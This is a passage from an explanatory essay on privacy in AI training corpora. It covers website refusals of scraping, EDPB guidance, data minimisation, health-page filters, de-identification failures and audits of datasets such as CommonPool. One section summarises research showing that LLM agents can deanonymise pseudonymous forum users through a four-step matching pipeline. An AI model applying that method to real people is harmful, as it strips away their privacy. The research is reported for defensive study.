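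Very few website owners refuse scraping when they have to turn the refusal on themselves. No more than 2.1% of the sites using Cloudflare had turned on its ready-made file, and 0.19% of live Squarespace sites had chosen its setting against AI crawlers. These rates don't show that the other owners were content to be scraped. Some want AI search tools to find them, and others have presumably never opened the settings page.

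Lawenda also found a flaw in the way researchers usually count refusals. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear in Common Crawl's records, and a count based on those records leaves most of them out. He tested this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from Slovakia's official register. Of those he could reach, 4.30% refused AI training. Among those that were also on the Common Crawl list, the rate was 2.94%, about a third lower.

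### Crawled in 2019, refused in 2024

A website can also refuse after it has been copied. Suppose the invented company got the health forum from an archive made in 2019, when the forum's robots.txt mentioned no AI crawler, and the owner added the ban in 2024. The ban applies to later visits and has no effect on existing copies. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so every later refusal that Longpre and colleagues recorded came too late to keep a site out of it.

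The company could argue that the copying was allowed when it happened, and that it is hard to build on a corpus whose permitted contents may change each year. Researchers also worry that they cannot repeat an experiment if its dataset keeps shrinking. But the owner's silence in 2019 does not show that they accepted AI training, which hardly any forum owner had heard of then. Websites began blocking OpenAI's crawler only in mid-2023. The 2024 ban is the first evidence of what the owner thinks about this use, and a company that has not yet trained its model can still act on it.

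In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) show that following a website's refusal to be scraped is practical. To build Apertus, a family of language models from Swiss public institutions, they ranked domains by how much text each contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They then fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked the AI crawlers on their list, they removed the blocked pages from every crawl made between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

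The method has gaps that matter for the invented corpus. A company that checked only 2 million of its 5 million sites would miss most of the small forums and family blogs. The Apertus team also treated a site as usable if it could not retrieve a robots.txt file, so closed sites counted as usable. If the health forum had shut down in 2022, its old posts would stay in the corpus because there was no longer an owner to refuse. Leaving out sensitive sites that have disappeared is safer.

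Removing a site from a corpus does not remove copies of its text that came from other sites. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, searched a corpus for passages that matched New York Times articles, before and after removing every site that had refused scraping. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. A forum member's words can likewise remain in a corpus after the forum is removed if another site quoted them.

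### What obeying costs

Fan and colleagues also measured how much performance a developer loses by obeying refusals. They define the "data compliance gap" as the difference in performance between two otherwise identical models, one trained with the refused pages and one without. They trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Removing the refused sites shrank the corpus by 8%.

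On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the model trained without sites that refused scraping averaged 42.8, which is not a meaningful difference. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, as if all of them had refused, gave an average of 42.6. However, the model trained without the refusing sites was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists and at spotting facts altered to mislead.

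Medicine was the clearest exception. When the researchers continued training a more advanced version of the model and added back medical sites that had refused scraping, its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test of biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of public health and science claims. The gains are small and come from few runs, but both suggest that refusals by medical publishers hurt a model's performance more than refusals by newspapers do.

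There are two reasons for caution. First, all seven researchers also worked on Apertus, which depends on the gap being small. Second, both models in the main comparison trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment tests whether the refused pages were better than the rest. It doesn't test what happens to a developer who has already used nearly all the good text available and would have to manage with 8% less. The researchers say the effect on larger models is an open question.

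Apertus offers some evidence on that question because its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and matched or beat some models released without their training data. A year later, in *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the same rule on refusals and conceded that fully open models are still less capable than models released without their data. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from obeying refusals, because the competitors may also have had more money, computing power and undisclosed data.

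A stricter approach is to use only text whose owner has given permission, so that an owner's silence counts as refusal. The Common Pile, a 2025 collection of openly licensed material, takes this approach, and the Apertus team took some of its programming code from a version of it. This rule would exclude the health forum, where few members would think to license their posts, and very likely the politician's website too, although she would be happy for anyone to copy it. Most web pages carry no open licence, so the loss of text would be far greater than 8%.

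But a licence settles only the copyright. If the blogger had put an open licence on the blog, a licensed corpus could include the sister's divorce and still appear properly authorised.

### A server file as a stand-in for a person's wishes

In its draft on scraping, the EDPB says developers should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt, ai.txt, CAPTCHAs or similar measures, so that they collect no more personal data than they need. A refusal also affects what users could reasonably expect, and therefore whether the developer can rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB does not treat a missing robots.txt as consent. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concludes that ignoring robots.txt now has consequences under the GDPR, in addition to any breach of copyright or the website's terms.

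In *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Hinfey (2026) argues that platforms, rather than the people whose personal data is online, usually control the files websites use to refuse scraping. A platform that switches to a no-AI setting may therefore override the wishes of a user who posted to reach everyone. Hinfey has an interest in the answer as chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping tools. But Lawenda's figures support the claim about control, at least for site owners, who often have not chosen the setting on their own sites.

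Hinfey then argues for symmetry, writing, "If absence is not consent, presence cannot be prohibition." That doesn't follow, because consent has to come from the person concerned, whereas a rule can protect people who did not write it. A landlord who bars door-to-door sellers from a block of flats does not speak for every tenant, but the tenants come to rely on the rule, and any tenant who wants a seller can phone one. Similarly, a forum member who wants her story in a training corpus can publish it somewhere open. Wrongly taking a page is also a worse mistake than wrongly skipping one, since the company may be unable to remove the page from the finished model, whereas skipping it loses only a little text.

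The complaint about competition is stronger. In 2017 Facebook's terms forbade automated collection of its users' content without its permission, and in 2025 its owner, Meta, began training on European users' public posts. So a platform's refusal can keep rivals out while its own developers use the data. This is a reason to make platforms follow the rules they set for others, but not a reason to let everyone scrape.

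Refusals also protect large publishers better than the people mentioned in personal blogs. When Fan and colleagues removed the sites that had refused, the share of news and science pages in the corpus fell, and the share of personal blogs rose. Large publishers have staff who update robots.txt, but someone mentioned in a relative's blog has no practical way to refuse. A company that obeys every refusal and does nothing else will have a corpus tilted slightly towards such people.

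Platforms could make the signal record a choice by asking each new site owner whether to allow scraping, a design that Lawenda describes and Cloudflare has used since July 2025. Forum software could go further by asking each member and storing the answer with her posts. Until such signals are common, the invented company should obey any refusal it finds, whatever its source, and treat silence as no evidence either way. It should drop its 2019 copy of the health forum. It can still ask members for permission through the moderators, because robots.txt applies only to crawlers.

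## Collecting less personal data

A website that permits crawling may still contain far more personal data than training a model requires. Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data its stated purpose requires, applies even when nobody has objected.

Researchers specify what data they will collect in a study protocol, the written plan that goes to the review board. Suppose a team wants to know whether members of the invented health forum who start a certain drug report sleeping badly. The protocol states that question and the variables needed to answer it: whether a post mentions the drug, whether it mentions sleep, and the month it was posted. The team doesn't need usernames, signature lines or threads about other treatments, so it doesn't collect them. If 3,000 of the forum's 200,000 posts mention the drug (an invented figure), the team doesn't collect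 the other 197,000. The protocol also sets a retention period. The team might promise to delete its copies of the posts a year after publishing and keep only the table of variables.

Because the team commits in advance to the data it will collect, the board can check each item against the research question. A researcher who later wants data on members' marriages has to ask the board again.

### When the purpose is a general model

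The company behind the invented corpus wants a model that can talk about anything. Almost any page might help with that, so a literal reading of "necessary for the purpose" excludes almost nothing.

The EDPB says in its draft on scraping that minimisation forbids collecting personal data the model does not need, but does not limit the size of the corpus. The company has to assess what the model needs before the crawl begins. But an engineer cannot tell from an aim as broad as "a commercial general-purpose model" whether to crawl a health forum.

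The necessity test for legitimate interest is more useful because it is comparative. Applying it to a corpus means asking whether the model would be worse without certain pages. A model does not need to learn that one particular member was exhausted in March 2011, even if it needs to learn how people describe exhaustion.

A developer can partly test whether it needs sensitive pages by reusing the paired-model design from Fan and colleagues' study of refusals. For each of its most sensitive kinds of site, it could train two small models, one with those pages and one without, then train another pair to test dropping all of them together. If the scores match, the developer can hardly call the pages necessary. Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, and no set of tests measures everything a model could learn from patients. Still, the result would give a regulator something to check,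 much as a research protocol does for an ethics board.

### The EDPB's steps

The EDPB sorts its measures by when a company should take them. According to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), the EDPB condensed them into a four-page summary for developers in October 2026.

Before collecting anything, the company should consider using synthetic data, which here means computer-generated text, instead of real people's words. A model could write fictional conversations between patients based on medical leaflets, and clinicians could correct them. This suits a company that knows what it wants the text to teach, but the conversations would lack anything patients know that the leaflets leave out. They may also still expose personal data, because a model trained on scraped forums could reproduce real posts.

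The company should also define precise collection criteria and list the personal data it expects to find. Rating sites by type would supply much of that list. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that these steps assume knowledge the company lacks, since it has to choose its filters before the crawl and learns what the crawl collected only afterwards.

The objection holds for stray remarks, such as one about a neighbour's arrest halfway down a page of recipes, but it is weaker for sites whose subject is obvious from the front page. The company can also run a pilot, as researchers do. Fetching three pages from each of the 5 million sites in the invented example would take 15 million requests, or 1.5% of the planned crawl, and would show which sites to examine more closely.

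The EDPB's exclusions fit this distinction because they apply to kinds of site that "structurally" contain sensitive data, such as sites and social networks used mainly by minors. Excluding these is feasible, since it is usually clear whom a homework site or a school-age gaming forum is for, and it would keep out the teenagers' forum that the American exemption for public information allows. It does much less for children who appear elsewhere. If the blogger in the invented corpus had written for years about a son's troubles at school, a rule about minors' sites would not exclude those posts.

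Filters should also keep out categories such as bank transactions and location data, where the company can separate them from other data. During and after the crawl, software should look for personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Names are harder to remove because they have no fixed format.

The draft lists time limits among its extra safeguards for the balancing test, not among its minimisation steps, so a company that adopts them strengthens its claim to a legitimate interest. If the forum's 200,000 posts were spread evenly over its twenty years, taking only the last five years would leave 50,000 and drop the posts whose authors had the least reason to foresee AI training.

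The company could also keep its copies for less time, which the EDPB mentions among the protections for people whom a company cannot notify individually. In the invented corpus, this mainly concerns the raw crawl, which still contains everything the filters later remove. Keeping the crawl lets engineers filter it again for the next model. The company could instead keep only the list of addresses and fetch the pages again. That would cost more, and some sites would have disappeared, but the new copy would leave out posts that members had since deleted.

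The early steps do little if the company buys a corpus instead of crawling the web. EPIC, an American privacy group that thinks scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful, told the EDPB on 30 October that many of the pre-scraping steps will go unused because the draft leaves out data brokers. The buyer can filter what it receives, but the broker still has the unfiltered copy and can sell it to others. A buyer could ask for the broker's collection criteria and list of sources, and turn down a dataset without them.

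### What developers already throw away

Developers already run quality filters over every page, so a privacy filter should add little work. Suppose quality filters and the removal of duplicates cut the hypothetical corpus from 1 billion pages to 400 million. A privacy filter that removed another 30 million would increase the number of pages removed by 5%. Software that can score a page for fluency can also score it for whether it describes somebody's illness. A developer who accepts that a quality filter sometimes removes a good page can't object in principle to a privacy filter that does the same.

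A quality filter removes the pages from which developers expect the model to learn least, but a privacy filter also removes some of the most useful ones, such as careful first-hand accounts of illness. In the experiments on refusals, dropping 8% of a corpus left small models' average scores unchanged. This suggests that a cut of about 3% would do little harm overall, though performance could still fall in some subjects.

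### The arithmetic of a health filter

Suppose that 2% of the billion pages, or 20 million, describe a particular person's health, and that the company trains a classifier to find them. All the figures in this example are invented. The classifier catches 95% of the health pages (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the other pages (its false-positive rate).

The classifier catches 19 million health pages and misses 1 million. It also flags 9.8 million of the 980 million harmless pages. The company discards 28.8 million pages, about 3% of the corpus, and about a third of them are harmless. Health pages fall from one page in 50 to about one in 970.

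A 1% false-positive rate discards many harmless pages because they far outnumber the sensitive ones, and the share of discarded pages that are mistakes is larger for rarer subjects. If only 1 million pages held the sensitive material, the same classifier would discard 950,000 of them and nearly 10 million harmless pages, so more than nine in ten discarded pages would be mistakes.

The company can make the classifier stricter or more lenient, and either choice has a price:

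| Setting (invented) | Recall | False-positive rate | Health pages left | Harmless pages discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 4 million | 980,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 1 million | 9.8 million |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 200,000 | 49 million |

A developer could use a strict filter for personal data on forums and family blogs, where ordinary people write about themselves and each other, and a lenient one on encyclopedias and newspapers.

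The totals also don't show which kinds of pages are false positives. Most will be pages that resemble accounts of illness without describing a real patient, such as hospital leaflets, textbook cases and chapters of novels. If the corpus held 30 million pages of general medical information and nearly all the 9.8 million mistakes came from them, the model would lose about a third of its medical training data. Fan and colleagues found that missing pages did the clearest damage in medicine.

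The classifier's misses also cluster on certain sites. It can easily catch a post that names a drug and a diagnosis, but it would have trouble catching one that reads "It's back, they want to start again on Monday," which every member of the forum would understand. If the classifier missed 5% of the forum's posts, 10,000 would stay in the corpus. Excluding the whole site removes those as well, so source exclusion works better for sites devoted to a sensitive subject, and a page filter suits sensitive material scattered across the rest of the web.

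People can check the filter by reading samples, but they will find harmless pages it discarded much more easily than health pages it kept. At three minutes a page, one reader could check 1,000 discarded pages in 50 hours and would expect about 340 to be harmless. The same reader would need 500 hours to check 10,000 kept pages and would expect to find only about ten health pages. The company would learn more by sampling kept pages where misses are likely, such as forums that its software had filed under hobbies.

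### Special category data collected by accident

The million health pages that slip through are also a legal problem, because EU law bans the use of health data without a specific exception. Jameson's October 2026 article, *Mind the gap*, observes that none of the exceptions fits model development neatly. The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others*, the 2019 ruling on search engines.

The case began when four people asked Google to remove links from search results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about an intimate relationship between a woman and the mayor she worked for. Others led to reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. Google refused, the French data protection authority closed the complaints, and France's Council of State referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

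The CJEU held that the ban applies to search engines, which Google had disputed, but that a search engine is responsible for listing a page and not for what somebody else wrote on it. The ban therefore applies to the operator only for those listings, when a person asks it to check a link, under the supervision of national authorities. A stricter reading would probably have made it impossible to index the web lawfully.

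The EDPB thinks the ruling may also be relevant to a company that scrapes for AI training, if four conditions hold:

- the scraping has relevant similarities to what a search engine does;
- the company collects special category data only incidentally, without intending to;
- the company finds it difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether it will collect such data;
- the company does what is in its power to prevent the data from spreading.

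The last condition applies throughout the model's life. Before the crawl, the company sets its collection criteria and filters and decides which sites to exclude. Afterwards, it deletes any special category data from its datasets as soon as it identifies it, including when someone sends a plausible request. During development, it tests whether outsiders can extract such data from the model and adds output filters. Once the model is in use, the company monitors the output and blocks any such data that gets past the filters.

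The third condition becomes harder to meet as classifiers improve. A company that ran no health filter could not plausibly claim that it collected all 20 million pages in the example by accident, since a filter would have found most of them. If it had run one, it could make that claim about the million pages the filter missed. The EDPB expects companies to keep up with the best available techniques, so the same argument may not work for the next corpus.

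National Law Review objects to comparing AI models with search engines. In its account, the Court gave search engines some leeway because they can undo the harm to one person by removing a result on request, and the removal can be verified. A trained model can't forget one person in that way. Output filters leave the data in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so counting filters in a company's favour rewards effort more than any reduction in the effect on people.

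The contrast is real but somewhat overdrawn, because delisting doesn't delete anything either. The photomontage could stay on YouTube while Google stopped showing the link in searches for the woman's name, which is also a filter on output. The objection is stronger when it comes to checking, because the woman can search her name and see whether the link has gone, but nobody can try every question that might lead a model to reveal a forum member's diagnosis. Output filters also stop working once a company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

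The EDPB also asks for more than the Court asked of Google, which could wait for a request. Until training starts, the corpus is a set of files from which the company can remove one person's pages about as reliably as Google can drop a link. The analogy with Google therefore holds only until training starts, and a company that relies on it should do most of its removal of personal data before then.

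The EU's member states want to write a similar rule into the GDPR, which would make the analogy unnecessary. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's October position would allow special category data in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. Deletion from a trained model will often count as impossible, so for models the fallback could become the usual rule. Even if this became law, it would not help with the health forum, because its 200,000 posts would hardly count as a residue.

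The legal categories also omit some things people want kept private. Divorce is not among them, so a filter based on these categories would keep the page about the blogger's sister. The same filter should catch the page if he had mentioned her depression, but the company still needs its separate rule about pages that name relatives.

### Who loses when sensitive pages disappear

These exclusions often disadvantage people they don't protect. A forum member whose posts stay out of the corpus keeps her privacy and gives up a little of the model's benefit. Someone who never posted but falls ill next year gets a worse answer from the model and no added privacy.

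How much a model loses when health forums are excluded depends on what other text covers the illness. For diabetes, it can learn from leaflets, textbooks and news reports, many of them written for the public. For a rare illness, the patients' own forum may hold most of the plain-language text that exists. Excluding all health forums is therefore worst for people with rare illnesses, who may also be the easiest to recognise from their posts.

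Filters for other special categories can affect minorities in a similar way. A woman who mentions her husband reveals her sexual orientation just as much as a man who mentions his, but a classifier trained on obvious examples will probably flag only the man. Gay people's pages about mortgages and holidays would then be removed more often than other people's, and more of the remaining text about gay people would come from journalists, campaigners and people who dislike them. The EDPB suggests leaving out publications that could expose people to abuse or prejudice. This is a sensible way to protect each writer, but if applied widely, it would also remove many of the same groups' own accounts of their lives.

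A company can reduce this loss without abandoning the filters. It can exempt by name the patients' associations and community groups that publish pages for outsiders. It should also exempt the politician in the invented corpus, whose political opinions are special category data that she plainly chose to publish. It can compare how often the classifier flags harmless pages by different groups of writers, and retrain the classifier if the rates differ widely. It can fill the remaining gaps by asking for text, as it could through the forum's moderators, or by paying people to write it.

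## Removing names and other identifiers

Pages that pass a company's filters still contain names, usernames, email addresses and telephone numbers. De-identification means removing or altering the details that show whom a record is about. Researchers use several forms of it to protect people they study without consent, and AI developers mostly use the simplest.

### How researchers disguise people

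Researchers start with direct identifiers, such as names, addresses and patient numbers, each of which can identify a person on its own. In the invented study of a drug and sleep, the team would not collect the health forum's usernames unless it needed to know which posts came from the same member. In that case, it could replace each username with a code and securely store the list matching codes to usernames. This is called pseudonymisation, and anyone who can get the list can reverse it.

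Quotations need more care because readers can search for them online, so researchers paraphrase them and then search for the paraphrase to check that it doesn't lead back to the post. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) described real people they had found in an AI dataset, but they rewrote the captions, blocked out faces and added false details. The computer scientist Amy Bruckman calls this method heavy disguise. They did this by choice, because their review board had already decided that the study did not involve human subjects.

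Researchers can also publish only grouped figures, such as the share of members on the drug who slept badly. This is usually safer, but subtracting one total from another can still reveal one person's data. The EDPB gives the example of a company that publishes the combined pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, in one team, earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

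A developer can't train a language model on aggregate totals, because the model learns from sentences. A language model could paraphrase all 200,000 posts on the forum, but this would smooth out the patients' own wording, which is much of the reason to want the posts. In practice, developers remove direct identifiers and leave the rest of the text alone. Two well-known releases of research data used the same method.

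### AOL and the Facebook dataset

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for academics to study. It had replaced usernames with numbers, but each person kept the same number across three months of searches. Within days, New York Times reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller identified user 4417749 from her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down, but other people had already copied it.

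No single search gave her away. The number did the damage, because it tied hundreds of harmless searches together until they described one person.

The second release was "Tastes, Ties, and Time", a Harvard team's set of Facebook data on about 1,700 college students, which Michael Zimmer has criticised since 2008. The team had removed names and ID numbers, obtained ethics board approval, withheld the university's name, and made users of the data promise not to identify anyone. Zimmer's 2010 article describes how he identified the university as Harvard without opening the student records. The public codebook described a private college in the north-eastern United States with 1,640 students in the year group, and it listed subjects that only Harvard taught under those names.

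Once the university was known, some students could be identified too. The codebook showed that some home states and nationalities had only one student each, so a classmate could have found that student's record and read the rest of it. The team withdrew the data.

These researchers were careful, their dataset was small enough to check by hand, and anyone could see the students' rare attributes in the codebook. A developer with a billion pages has no list of the rare attributes in them.

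### How developers scrub a corpus

Pattern matching is the tool that takes the least computation. A programmer writes a formula for what an email address looks like, and software flags every string that fits. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on one of the open corpora in the audit of website refusals, describes patterns for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. If a page had up to five matches, the developers replaced each with a marker for the kind of detail removed. If it had six or more, they dropped the page, reasoning that it probably disclosed other things as well. They masked details on 0.02% of the web pages and dropped 0.001%. In the invented corpus, that would be 200,000 pages masked and 10,000 dropped, which seems low given how many web pages list contact details.

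Other developers replace identifiers with harmless stand-ins so that the text still reads naturally. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, replaced email addresses with an obvious dummy address. It left telephone numbers in because its patterns flagged too many other numbers by mistake. A number that someone posted on a forum so that other members could call her would remain in a corpus made this way.

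Names follow no fixed pattern, so developers train a tagger, a small model that labels words that are part of a name, password or other identifier. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), the project behind the StarCoder models, which write computer code, had to make its own tagger because neither pattern matching nor commercial software was accurate enough. The project paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal details in 12,000 files, and they marked 22,950 of them. The resulting dataset contains other people's passwords and email addresses, so the project shares it only with approved users.

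*StarCoder* (2023) compares the tagger with pattern matching on files the tagger had not trained on. Precision is the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged, and recall is the share of real items found.

| Detail | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | Tagger: precision | Tagger: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
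| Access keys for online services | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% |
| Passwords | none | none | 71% | 96% |
| Names | none | none | 86% | 97% |
| Usernames | none | none | 52% | 75% |

Pattern matching finds email addresses nearly as well as a trained tagger does, but it is close to useless for access keys, which look like any other jumble of characters. Even paid labellers found only 74% of the usernames in 300 files that the researchers rechecked, and the project gave up on masking usernames in code. To reduce false alarms, it also counted something as a name only if it contained a space, so a single name such as "Marie" would have stayed in the data.

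In discussion threads, the project replaced each author's username with a number that showed only her place in that conversation. This suits the health forum well, because readers can still follow who is answering whom. The number doesn't carry over to the next thread, so nobody can use it to build up a profile of her, as they could with AOL's numbers. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also describes a gap in this method. The software masks only the usernames of people taking part in a thread, so if others mention a member by username in a thread she never joined, her username stays in the text.

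The second StarCoder project removed different identifiers depending on the source. It removed names, passwords and usernames from programmers' discussions, but only email addresses from scientific papers, where authors' names are included deliberately. Few developers seem to do this, although it would be easy for a company that had already rated its sources.

Cost is not a good reason to skip the tagger. Scanning 815 gigabytes of code took 800 hours on a single specialised chip. If the invented corpus held 5 kilobytes of text per page, the same tool would need about 4,900 chip-hours, or roughly $10,000 at $2 an hour (the page size and price are also invented).

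### Newer tools

In April, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for Privacy Filter, a free tagger small enough to run on a laptop. The tagger masks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, and users can trade precision for recall. According to the website WyldCode, the card's corrected results on a standard test are 96.8% precision and 98.1% recall.

Privacy Filter did much worse on a harder test. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests consist of short artificial texts with a handful of details each, and that every tool does best on its own maker's list of categories. Its own test has 200 documents, most of them modelled on real ones, with a median of 108 marked passages. Scores run up to 1, rewarding a tool for masking what must be removed and penalising it for masking harmless text. Privacy Filter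 scored 0.58, and no small tagger among the 35 entries scored higher. The strongest large language models, working as agents with software tools, averaged 0.71.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact 48 of the documents. The participants matched the researchers' labels for 89.4% of the details that anyone would remove, such as passwords, and 94.1% of the harmless text, but only 47.7% of the details whose sensitivity depends on context. On those 48 documents the best models scored 0.81 and the people 0.77, so the best software no longer does worse than human readers. The remaining problem is that people disagree about whether to remove details such as a town or a job title, and no tool can be accurate about details on which people have no settled answer. Much of the information that identifies a forum member depends on context in this way.

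### Six million missed identifiers

Suppose the pages that survive the invented company's filters contain 300 million names, addresses, numbers and usernames, and that its software finds 98% of them. It removes 294 million and leaves 6 million. If its precision is 97%, it also masks about 9 million harmless words. To bring the number left down to 3,000, it would need a recall of 99.999%, far beyond any tool above. (All these figures are invented, though 98% is close to the best published results.)

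Recall measures the share of identifying details that the software catches, but one missed detail can be enough to identify a person. The forum's 10,000 accounts wrote 20 posts each on average. If a member with 20 posts signed every one with her full name, and the software had an independent 2% chance of missing each signature, the chance that at least one survived would be 33%. In practice the misses are not independent, because a tool that recognises a signature once will usually recognise it again, so the true risk for such a member lies between 2% and 33%. The company can bring the risk closer to 2% by searching all of an account's posts for any name found in one of them, before it deletes the usernames.

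The 6 million will also be unevenly distributed, because software is most likely to miss unusual spellings, first names on their own, and names in languages with little labelled training text.

### The CommonPool audit

These estimates assume that a company measures its software on its own data. Hong and colleagues did so on another group's data when they audited CommonPool, the image collection covered in the audit of website terms, which in full holds 12.8 billion captions and links. Its makers had warned that it very likely contained sensitive data. Their main technical protection was face blurring, which the download tool applies unless the user turns it off.

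In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, 12.8 million samples, with the default settings. They used software to extract text from the pictures, then searched that text and the captions with keywords and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal details. Many of Presidio's matches were wrong, so they checked flagged samples themselves and counted only confirmed cases. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

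The estimate for résumés came from a chain of checks:

1. A keyword search for words such as "résumé" and "cover letter" found 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 still downloaded.
2. The researchers removed illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake ones, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile or news page with the same name matched at least three other details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168.

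Scaling 168 up a thousandfold gives 168,000 images, and the researchers estimate a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error. The usual headline figure of 136,000 is the low end of this range, and it leaves out résumés whose owners the researchers could not find. On the same scaling, some 800,000 images would show a résumé that looked real.

Of the 168 documents, 112 gave a physical address. Some gave a disability, a criminal record, the birth dates of the applicant's children or the contact details of referees, who had no part in putting the document online. More than 100 came from two domains, bing.net and pinimg.com, which serve copies of pictures for Microsoft's search engine and for Pinterest. An applicant who deleted her own copy would probably not have removed these copies.

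For faces, the researchers compared SCRFD, the free detector that CommonPool's makers had used, with Rekognition, Amazon's commercial one, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD found none. The researchers looked at all of these and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. At that rate, SCRFD would have missed real faces in about 109 million images across the collection, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

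Most of these faces are tiny and hard to recognise, though many are clear. The estimate is still too low, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and group photographs in which SCRFD found only some of the people. Of the 854 images, 52 also showed a name and 48 showed a young child. The missed faces were in darker images on average, and Hong and colleagues say this may reflect the known weakness of face detectors on darker skin.

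CommonPool's developers had reason to expect face detection to miss some faces, since in their own comparison SCRFD detected 90.5% of faces and Rekognition 93.8%. The protection also created a risk, because the published file gives the coordinates of each detected face, which anyone could use to crop out the faces and build a collection.

Photographs also often contain hidden tags written by the camera. In the sample, about 102,000 images had a location tag, and in a subsample the tag gave exact coordinates 28.6% of the time. That suggests that roughly 29 million images in the full collection record exactly where someone took them, and that about 6% of those also name a person. Removing these tags completely with software takes almost no effort, but the download tool saved them by default.

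The audit's counts are too low because its text searches were in English, a fifth of the links no longer worked, and keyword searches miss documents that don't contain the keywords. The undercount doesn't weaken the finding that a collection with a privacy measure in place can still expose people on this scale.

### Why free text gives people away

Masking names would have made Thelma Arnold harder to find, since her surname was one of the reporters' leads, but her other searches would still have pointed to Lilburn. Until recently, few people were traced from clues like these, because the work took a skilled person hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models remove the need for that labor.

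In one study, researchers gave an AI agent with web search a description of a person based on their posts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they could check the answers, then removed names, links and usernames. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), gave 25 wrong names, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so trying every account on a forum with 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

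The second test is closer to a scrubbed corpus. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after redacting parts of them. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 of the scientists, and the team checked by hand and judged nine of those names correct. The transcripts contained no names, but a few sentences about a research project were enough to identify someone.

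For larger numbers they built a procedure with four steps. Applied to the forum, it would go like this:

1. A language model reads a member's posts and lists whatever might identify her: a primary school teacher, twins, a move from the coast, a diagnosis in 2014.
2. Software converts the list into numbers that represent its meaning, and does the same for a large set of named profiles. It then picks out the closest profiles.
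3. A stronger model compares the best candidates with the posts and chooses one, or none.
4. The model states how confident it is, and the attacker discards the doubtful matches.

The researchers used this method to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for 987 people with LinkedIn profiles. When 99% of the matches had to be correct, they found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compares fixed lists of attributes found 0.1%.

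Success depended heavily on how much people had written. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the researchers split each person's comments into two accounts and tried to rejoin them using only opinions about films. They rejoined 3.1% of the accounts when the two halves had one film in common, and 48.1% when they had ten or more. Nine in ten matches were right. A woman who has told her story on the health forum for fifteen years is therefore at much greater risk than a member with one post, who is fairly safe.

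Lermen and colleagues accept that people who link their accounts to LinkedIn are easier to identify than most. For ethical reasons, they did not test their method on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, so the identification rate for people who are careful to hide their identity is unknown. They also mention a study in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so thorough editing by people who know the case can still protect identities. But courts edit one decision at a time, and no one will do that for a billion pages. Models have also improved since these tests.

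Lermen and colleagues suggest possible defences, such as limiting bulk access to posts and using language models to anonymise text by rewriting it, though rewriting still leaves clues. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block misuse, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

### The EDPB's test for anonymous data

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so a company would gain a great deal by showing that scrubbing had made its corpus anonymous. The EDPB's anonymisation draft sets out how to test this. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which can be done without a name. For example, a street may have many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog.

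Data that meet all three of the EDPB's criteria are safely anonymous:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that belongs to only one person. A record here means everything in the data that is known to concern the same individual, so longer records are likelier to be unique.
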